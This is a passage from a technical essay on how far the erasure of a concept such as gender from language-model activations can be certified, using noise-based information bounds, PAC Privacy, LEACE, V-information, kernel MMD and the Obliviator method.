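I(Z;C) ≤ I(Z;X) ≤ E[‖μ(X)‖²]/(2σ²) ≤ R²/(2σ²) nats

As before, the last limit holds for every population and needs no samples.

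For a two-valued concept, one can also bound probe accuracy directly. Two clipped vectors are at most 2R apart, and the best probe for two equally likely Gaussians whose means are 2R apart is correct with probability Φ(R/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Mixing many such pairs can't raise accuracy, so no probe has a balanced accuracy above Φ(R/σ). A population reaches this bound if all vectors of one class are at one point on the ball's surface and all vectors of the other class are at the opposite point.

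| Proven limit on the leak (bits) | Noise needed, σ/R | Accuracy cap from the bits | Direct accuracy cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 68.4% | 64.5% |
| 0.01 | 8.5 | 55.9% | 54.7% |
| 0.001 | 26.9 | 51.9% | 51.5% |

The hidden cells that ruled out a distribution-free bound from samples don't invalidate this one. They worked because an attacker could tell from Z which cell the input was in, and noise blurs that information. Suppose the clean vectors lie along a line cut into stripes of equal width, with labels that alternate from stripe to stripe. When σ is a tenth of the stripe width, the best probe is right 92% of the time. When σ equals the stripe width, it is right 50.3% of the time, even if it knows every boundary. A probe can still read labels from stripes much wider than σ, but a ball of radius R has little room for such stripes when σ is larger than R.

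A better analysis could not make the noise much smaller without knowing something about the population. Xiao and Devadas (2023) prove in *PAC Privacy* that if Gaussian noise keeps the information about the input below a small limit v for every population, its average length must be at least of order R√d/√v, where d is the number of coordinates. The recipe's noise has length R√d/√(2v), which is the same order.

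### Using the covariance

The spread of the activations is one such piece of knowledge. The information I(Z;X) is the differential entropy of Z minus that of the noise. Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the largest entropy, and the covariance of Z is Σ + σ²I, where Σ is the covariance of μ(X). Subtracting the two Gaussian entropies gives

I(Z;X) ≤ ½ ln det(I + Σ/σ²)

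With 768 uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance, the bound is 384 · ln(1 + 1/σ²) nats. Setting it to 0.01 nats gives σ ≈ 196. The released vector is then almost pure noise and contains at most 0.014 bits of information about the whole biography.

Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) prove in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* that the bound exceeds the true I(Z;X) by exactly the KL divergence between Z and a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. This excess can be large when the noise is small. For a label of ±1 with noise of 0.1, the bound is 3.33 bits and the true value is 1 bit. With noise of 1, the excess is only the 0.014 bits found earlier, and it almost vanishes with more noise because Z becomes nearly Gaussian. So at σ = 196 the bound is already close to the true I(Z;X), and the waste comes from using I(Z;X) to bound the leak about the concept.

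### Noise for the gap between the classes

The noise needed to hide only the concept grows with the distance between the two classes. Let A₀ and A₁ be the clean activation vectors of random inputs from class 0 and class 1. The Wasserstein distance W₂ between their distributions is the root mean square distance between paired vectors, under the pairing that makes this distance smallest. It is zero when the two classes have the same distribution.

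Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation*, use such pairings to bound a KL divergence after smoothing. Two Gaussians with variance σ² and centres g apart have a divergence of g²/(2σ²). KL divergence is convex, so averaging over the best pairing gives

D(p(z|0) ‖ p(z|1)) ≤ W₂²/(2σ²)

and the same in the other direction. The leak is an average of divergences from the overall distribution of Z, which is itself a mixture of the two class distributions. If π₀ and π₁ are the class shares, convexity gives

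I(Z;C) ≤ π₀π₁ [D(p(z|0)‖p(z|1)) + D(p(z|1)‖p(z|0))] ≤ π₀π₁W₂²/σ²

For balanced classes and a gap of 1, noise of σ = 5 keeps the leak at or below 0.01 nats.

A slightly different argument halves the bound. Draw a pair (A₀, A₁) from the best pairing without looking at C, and then release the member of the pair that C selects, plus noise. This gives Z and C the same joint distribution as before. Telling an attacker the pair can only help, and the attacker then faces just two possible centres, for which the covariance bound gives at most π₀π₁‖A₀ − A₁‖²/(2σ²). Averaging over pairs yields

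I(Z;C) ≤ π₀π₁W₂²/(2σ²)

so σ = 3.5 is enough for the same gap.

The required noise can be much smaller than under the covariance bound. Suppose the activations are Gaussian with 768 independent coordinates of unit variance within each class, and the classes differ only by a shift of 1 in one direction. At σ = 3.5, Z still holds about 43 bits of information about the input, compared with 0.014 bits at σ = 196. An erasure method that brings the classes closer together reduces the required noise in proportion, which is a good reason to erase before adding noise.

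### Why samples rarely certify a small gap

The designer still has to estimate W₂ from samples, which is again difficult because samples in high dimensions are far apart even when they come from the same distribution. Hidden cells are harmless this time, since neighbouring cells with opposite labels are close together and add almost nothing to W₂.

If vectors are clipped to norm R, an auditor can compute a valid upper limit on the true W₂² from samples. The measured W₂² between two samples is on average at least the true value, and with n vectors per class, replacing one vector changes the measurement by at most 4R²/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, the true W₂² is therefore at most the measured value plus 4R²√(ln 100 / n), with 99% confidence. With R = 30 and 10,000 vectors per class, this margin is 77.

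If two classes have identical distributions, the true gap between them is zero and no noise is needed. But with 768 independent coordinates of unit variance, as before, two random vectors are about 39 apart, and even the closest of 10,000 vectors is about 36 away. The measured W₂² is therefore at least about 1,320, and keeping the certified leak at 0.01 nats requires σ ≈ 130, only a third less than the covariance bound requires.

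More data hardly reduces the error in the measured W₂². Goldfeld and colleagues note that with n samples this error shrinks like n^(−2/d) when the dimension d is large. Halving it takes 2³⁸⁴ times as many samples in 768 dimensions, and 33 million times as many in the 50 dimensions that Saillenfest and Lemberger kept.

### Auditing the noisy vector instead

A better approach is to measure the distance between the classes after the noise. Centre a Gaussian with variance σ² on each clean vector in the sample and average these Gaussians within each class. This gives two mixtures with known densities, so the auditor can compute the total variation distance between them by simulation, to any precision. As with finite representations, the measured distance is on average at least the true one, and replacing one vector moves it by at most 1/n. With probability at least 1 − δ,

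TV(true) ≤ TV(measured) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

This holds for every population and every σ. It doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the noise is part of the encoder and the auditor knows its density exactly.

The certificate is useful only if the measured distance is small. Goldfeld and colleagues show that the expected chi-squared divergence between such a mixture, built from n samples, and the true noisy distribution is I_χ²/n. Here I_χ² is the chi-squared information between the clean and the noisy vector, which also governs Gitiaux and Rangwala's auditor. After perfect erasure, the measured distance therefore averages at most √(I_χ²/(2n)). For Gaussian activations, I_χ² = e^(2I) − 1, where I is the information in nats that Z keeps about the clean vector.

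The table applies this to 768 independent Gaussian coordinates of unit variance, with perfect erasure, 50,000 vectors per class and 99% confidence.

| Noise σ | Information kept about the vector (bits) | Accuracy cap an auditor would typically certify, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 196 | 0.01 | 50.5% |
| 20 | 1.4 | 50.9% |
| 14 | 2.8 | 51.6% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 57.7% |
| 8 | 8.6 | none |

The limiting factor is how much information Z keeps, rather than the dimension itself. If the designer first projects the vector onto 10 coordinates, noise of 0.93 gives the same 5.5 bits and cap of 57.7%. The number of samples must exceed roughly the square of the number of inputs that Z can distinguish, so an auditor can certify a few bits of useful content but not hundreds.

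Estimating the leak in bits is harder than capping accuracy. Goldfeld and colleagues estimate the differential entropy of a noisy vector, and subtracting the average entropy within classes gives I(Z;C). Their estimator computes the entropy of the same Gaussian mixture, and its error falls as 1/√n whatever the dimension. Pichler and colleagues attribute this rate to the Gaussian noise, which gives the density a known Lipschitz constant. But the error also has a factor that grows exponentially with the dimension, though more slowly when the noise is larger. Goldfeld and colleagues prove that no estimator avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

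In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) applied the estimator to a small network with 12 inputs and no layer wider than 10 units. Their theorem required 4 billion samples for an error of about 0.8 nats. They used 4 million because adding more didn't change the results. That check is reasonable for studying how information changes during training, but it doesn't prove that 4 million samples keep the error within 0.8 nats, and even that error is larger than the most a yes-or-no concept can leak.

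### How much noise a network tolerates

The same 2018 paper reports how noise affects accuracy. It adds Gaussian noise after each hidden layer of an MNIST classifier, during both training and use. One of these layers has 128 units with values between −1 and 1, so each has variance at most 1. The last column gives the covariance bound for that layer.

| Noise σ | Errors on 10,000 images | Limit on the layer's information (bits) |
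|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | none |
| 0.05 | 50 | 553 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 426 |
| 0.2 | 86 | 301 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 | 149 |

Adding noise with σ = 0.1 barely affects the network's accuracy, but the upper bound on the leaked information is 426 bits. At σ = 0.5 the network misclassifies 22% of the images, and the bound is still far above 1 bit. Lowering it to 1 bit would require σ ≈ 9.6, about a hundred times what the network tolerates.

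These figures show that a designer can't count on the covariance bound to give a useful guarantee at a noise level that leaves accuracy intact. They don't show that erasing one concept would reduce accuracy as much, because the network was small and the bound covers all information about the image. The conflict between accuracy and the guarantee is likely to be sharper in language models, whose activations usually hold more information that users want to keep.

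### PAC Privacy

Xiao and Devadas turned the covariance bound into an automatic procedure. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. Their framework asks how likely an attacker who knows the data distribution and the algorithm is to reconstruct secret data from a published output. Success can mean anything the user specifies, such as recovering a record or guessing whether somebody was in the dataset. If the best guess without the output succeeds with probability p₀, and with it p, they prove that

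p ln(p/p₀) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−p₀)) ≤ I(X; output)

For two equally likely answers, this is Fano's inequality again. For 100 equally likely secrets, a limit of 1 nat lets the success rate rise from 1% to at most 36%.

The procedure requires no knowledge of the function that produces the output, except that the output has length at most r, which clipping ensures.

1. Run the function on m randomly drawn inputs and compute the covariance of the outputs.
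2. Find the principal directions of this covariance and the variance λᵢ along each one.
3. Add noise of variance √λᵢ · Σⱼ√λⱼ / (2v) along direction i, after adding a small safety term to every λ.

With enough draws, the mutual information is at most v + β with confidence 1 − γ, where the user picks v, β and γ. If some of the large variances are too close together to identify their directions reliably, the procedure adds equal noise in every direction instead.

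Shaping the noise helps when a few directions have most of the variance. If 50 of 768 directions have variance 10 and the rest have variance 0.01, the shaped noise vector is 2.7 times shorter than one with equal noise in every direction and the same guarantee. When all directions have equal variance, shaping doesn't help, and σ is still about 196 for a limit of 0.01 nats.

The theorem doesn't give the value of the universal constant in its formula for m, but a second procedure has explicit constants. It draws m ≥ 8r⁴ ln(1/γ)/c² pairs of inputs, computes the average squared distance ψ between their outputs, and adds noise of variance (ψ + c)/(2v) in every direction. For the 768 unit-variance coordinates with r = 30, c = 90 and 99% confidence, this takes about 3,700 pairs and gives σ ≈ 285. This σ is larger than 196 mainly because ψ is twice the total variance, the same factor of two that separated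 CLUB from the best centred Gaussian.

For functions with internal randomness, the second procedure compares blocks of outputs, matched in the order that minimizes the distance between them. If the concept C is the secret and the choice of biography is the randomness, this distance is the measured W₂² between the classes. The procedure then gives the gap bound π₀π₁W₂²/σ² and has the same trouble in high dimensions.

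Xiao and Devadas got good results when the output aggregated data from many people. In one experiment, they published the average of a random half of the 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, an image dataset. This average has 3,072 pixel values. To leak less than 1 nat of information about which pictures were included, the first procedure needed noise of average length 0.28, and the second needed 3.94. A worst-case analysis required 17.7. In another experiment, they published all 24,790 weights of a network trained on half of MNIST. Noise of length 3.7 gave the same 1-nat limit and reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%.

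A limit of 1 nat does not protect any particular person, though, because a yes-or-no answer holds less than that. Releasing the average picture could in principle reveal one person's membership completely. Since the pictures were chosen independently, the leak averages at most 1/60,000 nat per picture. The method suits an average over thousands of people because no single input has much influence on the result. An activation depends on one input, and hiding that input also hides most of the information the activation is meant to carry.

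Zhang and Vorobeychik try to tighten the Gaussian bound by estimating the gap between it and the true information, then subtracting that gap. One version estimates the gap with a variational formula for the KL divergence. Subtracting a lower bound on the gap still leaves a valid upper bound on the information, so this is one of the few places where a lower bound helps a certificate. They also propose a procedure based on a game in which one player chooses the smallest noise that meets the target and the other infers the secret as well as possible. They report that it balances privacy and usefulness better than PAC Privacy and differential privacy. The theory assumes that the second player infers optimally. If a trained network fell short of this, it would overestimate the remaining uncertainty, as any suboptimal probe does, and the first player would add too little noise.

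### Where the noise has to be

All these bounds apply to the noisy vector. If an auditor adds noise only to make the estimate possible, and the system releases clean vectors, the estimate gives no upper bound on what the clean vectors leak. For example, if the clean activation is 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, adding noise of σ = 1 limits the leak to at most 0.00005 nats, but anyone who receives the clean activation can identify the class.

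In their 2018 paper, Goldfeld and colleagues required the randomness to be intrinsic to the network. They explain that in a noiseless network with strictly increasing activation functions, the mutual information between the input and a layer is either infinite or constant throughout training. Earlier studies had reported that it fell, but they binned the activations, and their measurements tracked how tightly the activations clustered. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) likewise describes networks trained with the noisy activation values.

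Noise added at one layer also limits the leak from every later layer, by the data processing inequality, provided nothing bypasses the noise. The bound doesn't cover a system that also exposes an earlier layer or the text. Unlike the clipped bound, the covariance bound depends on the population of inputs, and Σ may be larger for the inputs that arrive after release.

The attacker must also be unable to reproduce the noise. Computers usually generate noise from a seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the program can subtract the noise and recover the clean vector. Even if the seed is secret, the guarantee depends on the assumption that nobody can distinguish the generator's output from true randomness, so it is no longer purely information-theoretic.

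### Tokens, layers and repeated queries

Small leaks add up over repeated releases, as they did over many tweets by one author. If a system returns the same activation 100 times with fresh noise, averaging the results cuts the noise's standard deviation to a tenth. At σ = 8.5R, where a single release leaks at most 0.01 bits, this raises the best probe's accuracy on the worst population from 54.7% to 88.0%. Storing the noisy vector and returning it for identical requests stops this attack, but a slightly reworded input still gets fresh noise.

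A language model also produces one vector per token in every layer. A text of 60 tokens in a 12-layer model gives 720 vectors, so releasing them all multiplies the limit by 720. Bringing the limit back to its original value takes 27 times as much noise, or σ ≈ 228R.

If the functions are fixed in advance and the noise is independent across releases, the bounds on I(Z;X) for each release can be summed to bound the joint leak about X. Xiao and Devadas write that mutual information can't be summed this way in general, but it can here because the second release is independent of the first given the input, and seeing the first can't raise the entropy of the second. Bounds on the leak about C alone can't be summed, as the example of the two signs showed, so an auditor has to sum the bounds on I(Z;X) or certify all the released vectors jointly.

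The covariance bounds for individual queries can't simply be added when the queries are adaptive. Suppose a query asks for a yes-or-no property that 1% of inputs have. Its variance is 0.0099, so a little noise is enough. But if earlier answers have narrowed the secret to a group in which half the inputs have the property, the variance is 0.25, and the bound with the same noise is about 25 times higher. The clipped bounds can still be added, because R²/(2σ²) holds for any input distribution, including the one that remains after earlier answers.

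In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) recalculate the noise for every query. They train 128 models, each on a different half of the data, and secretly choose one to answer. For each query, they compute how much the 128 predictions vary, weighting each model by the probability an ideal attacker would by then give to its being the chosen one. They calibrate the noise to that variation, release only the winning class, and update the probabilities with Bayes' rule. They prove that the total information leaked is again at most the sum of the limits for the individual queries.

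Predictions need little noise because most of the 128 models usually agree. On CIFAR-10, the system reached 87.79% accuracy with a limit of 2⁻³² nats per query. After a million queries at that limit, nobody can guess with more than 51.08% accuracy whether a given picture was in the training half. With a limit of 2⁻¹⁶ nats, that cap is 50.3% after one query, 76.9% after 10,000 and 100% after a million. To keep the leak from growing with each query, Zhu and colleagues also used 210,000 noisy answers to label public images and trained a new model on those images. It reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 50.49%, and users can query it without limit because it is computed from answers already released.

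The method depends on the curator knowing exactly how the output varies with the secret. With 128 candidate models, the curator can learn this by running them all. When the secret is the gender behind a biography, the same update needs the density of the activation within each gender, which the auditor doesn't know. To bound the total leak over repeated releases of activations, the auditor must therefore either use clipping, which requires much more noise, or certify a fixed number of releases together.

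## What can be certified against a restricted family of probes?

A designer who can't tolerate that much noise can make the weaker guarantee that no probe in a stated family beats chance by more than a stated margin. Samples alone can support this guarantee if the family is limited enough and the auditor can find its best probe. The designer must also specify a score, such as cross-entropy or accuracy, because the same family can do no better than chance on one score and much better on another.

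### Linear probes and equal class means

A linear probe computes b + Bz, one score per label, from a vector b and a matrix B. Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* that three conditions are equivalent if every label occurs with positive probability:

1. The mean of Z is the same for every label.
2. Every coordinate of Z has zero covariance with every label indicator (a variable that is 1 for that label and 0 otherwise).
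3. No linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any loss that is convex in the scores, such as cross-entropy.

The first two are equivalent by a one-line calculation. If m is the overall mean of Z and m_c its mean for label c, then

Cov(Z, 1[C=c]) = p(c)·(m_c − m)

and p(c) is positive, so the covariance is zero exactly when m_c = m.

Equal means imply the third condition through Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average:

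E[L(b + BZ, C)] ≥ Σ p(c) L(b + B·m_c, c) = Σ p(c) L(b + B·m, c)

The last expression is the loss of the constant prediction b + Bm, so every linear probe has at least as high a loss as some constant prediction.

For the reverse direction, take the cross-entropy loss and a concept C that equals 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise. The best constant prediction is π. If we add a term wᵀZ to its logit, the gradient of the loss with respect to w at w = 0 is E[(π − C)Z] = −Cov(C,Z). If the covariance isn't zero, a small step against the gradient lowers the loss, so the constant was not the best linear probe. Belrose and colleagues prove this for any number of labels.

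This theorem doesn't cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Logistic regression learns nothing about C from the two signs in the XOR example, but a probe that uses only a weighted sum and a threshold can predict C with 75% accuracy. It guesses 0 when S₁ + S₂ > 1 and 1 otherwise. The condition holds for half the inputs with C = 0 and for none with C = 1.

Outliers can make the discrepancy larger. Suppose Z is 1 for nine tenths of class 1 and −9 for the rest, and −1 for nine tenths of class 0 and +9 for the rest. Both means are zero, yet the sign of Z predicts the class correctly 90% of the time. The discrepancy can also arise without outliers. If both classes are Gaussian with mean zero and one has twice the standard deviation of the other, a single threshold reaches 58% balanced accuracy.

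*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. In the example with outliers, the AUROC is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for chance.

### What LEACE removes, and what a sample can confirm

The LEACE eraser is the affine function that equalises the class means while moving the activations as little as possible on average:

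Z = X − W⁺PW(X − E[X])

The matrix W rescales the activations so that every direction has equal variance, P projects onto the directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a two-valued concept, the erasure removes one direction.

*LEACE* illustrates the formula with two features, X₁ and X₂ = X₁ + C, where X₁ and C are independent signs. Setting X₂ to zero would remove C, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces X₂ with X₁, which removes C with an average squared change of only 1, because X₁ already predicts part of X₂. The result does not depend on C, so the erasure is perfect. If X is the pair of XOR signs, however, the class means are already equal, so LEACE returns X unchanged and Z still contains the full bit of information about C.

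After LEACE was applied to BERT vectors of the biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance. A classifier for occupation still reached 77.3% accuracy, down from 79.3%. The typical gap between its true positive rates for women and men in the same occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose again to 0.158. One likely reason is that women and men can have the same mean vector over all biographies but different means within an occupation.

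The theorem is about the population, but the designer computes the eraser from a sample. The eraser makes the class means exactly equal on that sample, so every linear probe fitted to that sample is at chance under cross-entropy, even if linear probes can still beat chance on the population.

To see how much can remain, suppose each class is Gaussian with 768 independent coordinates of unit variance, and the class means are 1 apart. The best probe is linear and is right 69% of the time. A designer with 10,000 vectors per class estimates the difference between the means with an error of length about √(2·768/10,000) = 0.39. The simplest linear eraser removes the estimated direction, which doesn't quite match the true one, so the class means remain about 0.36 apart. A linear probe trained on more data can then be right 57% of the time.

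Fresh samples can show that the population means are close, but only if the vectors have bounded length. Without a bound, a rare, very long vector could shift a mean without appearing in the sample. Even with a bound, no sample can show that the two means are exactly equal.

### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version of mutual information for any family V of probes. Each probe f turns a vector into a probability for every label. The family must also allow a probe to ignore its input. Then

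H_V(C|Z) = lowest value of E[−log f(C|Z)] over the probes f in V

I_V(Z→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|Z)

where H_V(C) is the lowest loss of a probe that receives no input. If V contains every possible probe, I_V is the ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller but still contains all constant predictions, I_V lies between 0 and I(Z;C). For linear probes, I_V is zero exactly when the class means are equal. The XOR signs therefore have zero V-information for this family, although I(Z;C) is 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same gap for any representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form.

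Unlike mutual information, V-information can have a useful distribution-free upper bound. Xu and colleagues prove that if every log probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the value computed from n samples differs from the true one by at most

4·R_n + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

R_n is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how strongly its log probabilities can correlate with random signs attached to the samples, so a family that can fit pure noise has high complexity.

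For example, suppose limits on the lengths of the vectors and the weights keep every logit of a linear probe between −3 and 3. Then R_n is at most 3/√n and B is 3.05. With 100,000 samples and 99% confidence, the margin is 0.10 nats, or 0.15 bits.

An auditor who only needs an upper limit can do better. Let f* be the family's best probe on the population. Its loss on the sample exceeds its true loss by at most a Hoeffding margin, with 99% confidence, and the probe that fits the sample best has a loss no higher than that. So

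I_V(Z→C) ≤ H_V(C) − (lowest loss on the sample) + margin

For a balanced concept and logits between −3 and 3, the margin is 3·√(ln(100)/(2n)), which is 0.014 nats or 0.021 bits for the same 100,000 samples. The auditor uses the loss on the data used to fit the probe, so overfitting only makes the certificate looser. With 768 coordinates and perfect erasure, overfitting adds at most about 0.004 nats to the certificate. A lower bound on the leak requires held-out data.

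The limits on the weights determine how useful this guarantee is. If the vectors have length 30, a limit of 3 on the logit allows only weights of length 0.1, which excludes the best probe for the Gaussian classes above because it needs weights of length 1. Allowing logits up to 30 would include that probe, but the margin would rise tenfold to 0.21 bits.

An auditor also can't use Fano's inequality to turn a small V-information into a cap on the accuracy of the probes in V. In the example with outliers, the linear family has zero V-information, yet the sign of a linear score is right 90% of the time. The auditor could score probes by accuracy instead, but finding the most accurate linear threshold on a sample is computationally hard in high dimensions.

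### The best probe has to be found

The bound refers to the lowest loss that any probe in V reaches on the sample. If training stops at a probe whose loss is higher by η, the computed V-information is too low by η, so η must be added to the bound.

For logistic regression, the auditor can bound η. The loss is convex, so if the weights have length at most A, the excess loss at any weight vector is at most 2A times the length of the gradient there. A few more training steps make this bound negligible.

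For a neural network, a vanishing gradient proves much less, because training may have stopped at a poor local minimum or on a plateau. No practical method certifies that a trained network of useful size has the lowest possible loss. The gap η between its loss and that of the best network with the same architecture is therefore unknown, just like the gap between any probe's loss and H(C|Z), the loss of the best possible probe.

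Even finding the optimum might not help. A network with enough weights can memorise every label in the sample, so its lowest loss on the sample is close to zero. The resulting upper bound is about H(C), as the impossibility result for all probes implies. A family gives a useful certificate only if it is too small to memorise the sample.

### Kernel probes and the maximum mean discrepancy

Kernel methods give a family of nonlinear probes whose best member can be written in closed form. A kernel k(z,z′) measures the similarity of two vectors. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2s²)), where the auditor chooses the width s. Each kernel is an inner product, k(z,z′) = ⟨φ(z), φ(z′)⟩, where the feature map φ sends vectors into a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. The probes are linear functions in that space, f(z) = ⟨f, φ(z)⟩. Limiting the length of f to 1 gives a unit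 ball of probes, and if k(z,z) is at most 1, their scores lie between −1 and 1.

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the largest difference between the average scores that a probe in the ball gives to the two classes. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the class means of φ(Z). The difference for a probe f is ⟨f, μ₁ − μ₀⟩, which is largest when f points along μ₁ − μ₀, so

MMD = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

MMD² = E[k(Z₁,Z₁′)] + E[k(Z₀,Z₀′)] − 2·E[k(Z₀,Z₁)]

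where Z₁ and Z₁′ are independent draws from class 1, and likewise for class 0. The auditor can therefore compute the score of the best probe from pairwise similarities, without training anything. An MMD of zero is the LEACE condition of equal class means, applied to φ(Z) instead of Z.

The same McDiarmid argument as for finite representations gives an upper bound. Replacing one of n vectors in a class moves the measured MMD by at most 2/n, so

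P(true MMD ≥ measured MMD + t) ≤ e^(−nt²/4)

With 50,000 samples per class and 99% confidence, the auditor adds 0.019 to the measured MMD. A common alternative, which bounds the sampling error of each class mean separately, adds 0.038. After perfect erasure the measured MMD averages at most √(2/n) = 0.006, so the auditor would typically certify an upper bound of about 0.026.

This limit becomes a limit on accuracy if a probe guesses label 1 with probability (1 + f(z))/2. Its balanced accuracy is then one half plus a quarter of the difference between the average scores, so a limit of 0.026 means at most 50.6%. A probe whose f has length 10 can have a difference ten times as large, so its balanced accuracy is at most 56.4% if its scores also stay between −1 and 1.

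This certificate holds for every population, and the number of coordinates doesn't appear in it. The hidden cells don't contradict it, because a function that jumps up and down between tiny cells has an extremely large norm in the kernel's space and so lies far outside the unit ball.

Linear probes are a special case. For vectors of length at most R, the kernel z·z′/R² gives linear probes with weights of length at most 1/R, and the MMD is the distance between the class means divided by R. Suppose there are 768 coordinates of unit variance, R = 30, and the same 50,000 samples per class. Even after perfect erasure, an auditor would certify only that the means are within about 0.75 of each other. If the classes are Gaussian, means that far apart still allow 65% accuracy.

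The unit ball of a Gaussian kernel can also exclude very simple rules. For the XOR signs, the formula gives MMD = 1 − e^(−2/s²).

| Kernel width s | MMD of the two signs | Highest accuracy in the unit ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.865 | 71.6% |
| 3 | 0.199 | 55.0% |
| 10 | 0.020 | 50.5% |

In all three rows, a probe that multiplies the signs is always right. Narrowing the kernel doesn't help in high dimensions, because almost all pairs of vectors then have a similarity near zero. The width is commonly set near the typical distance between two vectors, which is about 39 for 768 coordinates of unit variance. With that width, if two of the coordinates are the XOR signs and the other 766 are unrelated Gaussian noise, the MMD is about 0.001. An auditor could truthfully certify that no probe in the ball does noticeably better than chance, even though two coordinates of Z determine C.

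### Obliviator

HSIC, which Simai and colleagues use to measure dependence, extends the idea to concepts with any number of values. It is the squared size of the covariance between the features of Z and the features of C. For a concept coded as 0 and 1, with class shares π₀ and π₁, it equals (π₀π₁)²·MMD², so a finite-sample bound on MMD also bounds HSIC. Obliviator also uses HSIC as a training penalty.

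Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a series of small networks, each of which takes the previous output as its input. Each network has one hidden layer of 256 units and minimises

HSIC(Z,C) − τ₁·HSIC(Z,X) − τ₂·HSIC(Z,X′) − τ₃·HSIC(Z,Y)

Here X is the original activation, X′ the input to the current network and Y the task label, if there is one. The weights τ set how much each kind of useful information counts. Between networks, a second step selects functions of Z that have zero covariance with C in the kernel's feature space and covary as strongly as possible with X, X′ and Y. The values of these functions become the next network's input.

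Akbari and colleagues normalise each vector, as Simai and colleagues do, and approximate the kernel with at most 6,000 random features because the exact calculation needs a similarity for every pair of samples.

They compared the result with five earlier methods, which they tested more strictly than usual. For every method they trained three neural probes with two hidden layers and seven support vector machines with Gaussian kernels, and reported the highest of the ten accuracies. The concept was gender in the biographies, and dialect (labelled as race) in two datasets of tweets. The table shows how far above chance the probes still scored after the best earlier method was applied.

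| Dataset | Fine-tuned BERT, with task labels | Frozen BERT, no task labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, mention | 12 points | 12 points |
| Tweets, sentiment | 13 points | 9 points |
| Biographies | 14 points | 8 points |

Obliviator brought the probes to about chance in all six cases. KRaM, one of the earlier methods, also targeted nonlinear probes. It was designed to push vectors with the same label apart while keeping the volume of the whole set of vectors roughly constant (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023, *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*). That objective does not limit what a probe can recover.

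On frozen BERT vectors of the biographies, without task labels, erasure took 483 seconds, 324 of them spent lowering the gender probe's accuracy from 60% to chance. The loss of task accuracy depended on how the concept and the task were related. On tweets with an even mix of dialects in each sentiment class, sentiment accuracy was still 74.5% once the dialect probe had fallen to 55%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the sad ones in the other, sentiment accuracy was 57.8%. Akbari and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a biased estimate of HSIC, but some loss is unavoidable when the task label predicts the concept.

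In a side experiment, Akbari and colleagues trained a single, deeper encoder without the second step. The neural probes scored at chance on its output, while a support vector machine with a narrow kernel reached about 80%. After the researchers reduced the dimension of the vectors with their kernel step, the neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine. The concept was still there, but the neural probes had missed it because training was difficult. A certificate based on those first probes for a family of neural networks would have been false.

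Akbari and colleagues also checked training accuracy, which is the right quantity for an upper bound on what a family of probes can recover. After erasure, a network with five hidden layers could not predict gender even on its training data. They add that a flexible enough probe could always overfit a finite sample in many dimensions, so the check depends on a sensible choice of probe.

Akbari and colleagues treat a near-zero HSIC as independence, but their sample estimate assumes, as they state, that any dependence between the variables is smooth. If the scoring functions could vary arbitrarily sharply, some would link Z to C in a sample even if the two were independent. Hidden cells violate the smoothness assumption completely, and the pair of signs among 768 coordinates shows that even mild structure can fall below the sampling error. The random features add a further restriction, because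 a finite set of them can have zero covariance with C while Z still depends on C. Obliviator's evidence is therefore strong probing rather than a certificate, and Akbari and colleagues call a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure an open problem.

### What a later layer can compute

An upper bound on I(Z;C) also limits the information about C in anything computed from Z. A bound for a restricted family of probes doesn't, because a later step can transform Z in ways those probes can't, letting them recover more about C.

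For the XOR signs, two ordinary units of a neural network are enough:

max(0, S₁ + S₂) + max(0, −S₁ − S₂)

The sum is 2 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ. A linear probe on the output of these units recovers C perfectly, so the V-information for linear probes rises from 0 to 1 bit in a single layer. Xu and colleagues consider this a strength of their measure because it explains why learning features is useful. Their example is an encrypted message, which is useless to an ordinary text classifier until someone decrypts it. For erasure, this means that the data processing inequality no longer guarantees that a certificate at one layer holds at later layers.

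The guarantee still holds after a later step t only if every probe in the family, applied to t(Z), is equivalent to a probe in the family applied to Z. Linear probes have this property for linear steps, but if their weights are bounded, the step must also not enlarge them. The unit ball of a Gaussian kernel lacks this property even for rescaling. Multiplying the two signs by 10 has the same effect as shrinking the kernel width from 10 to 1, which raises their MMD from 0.020 to 0.865.

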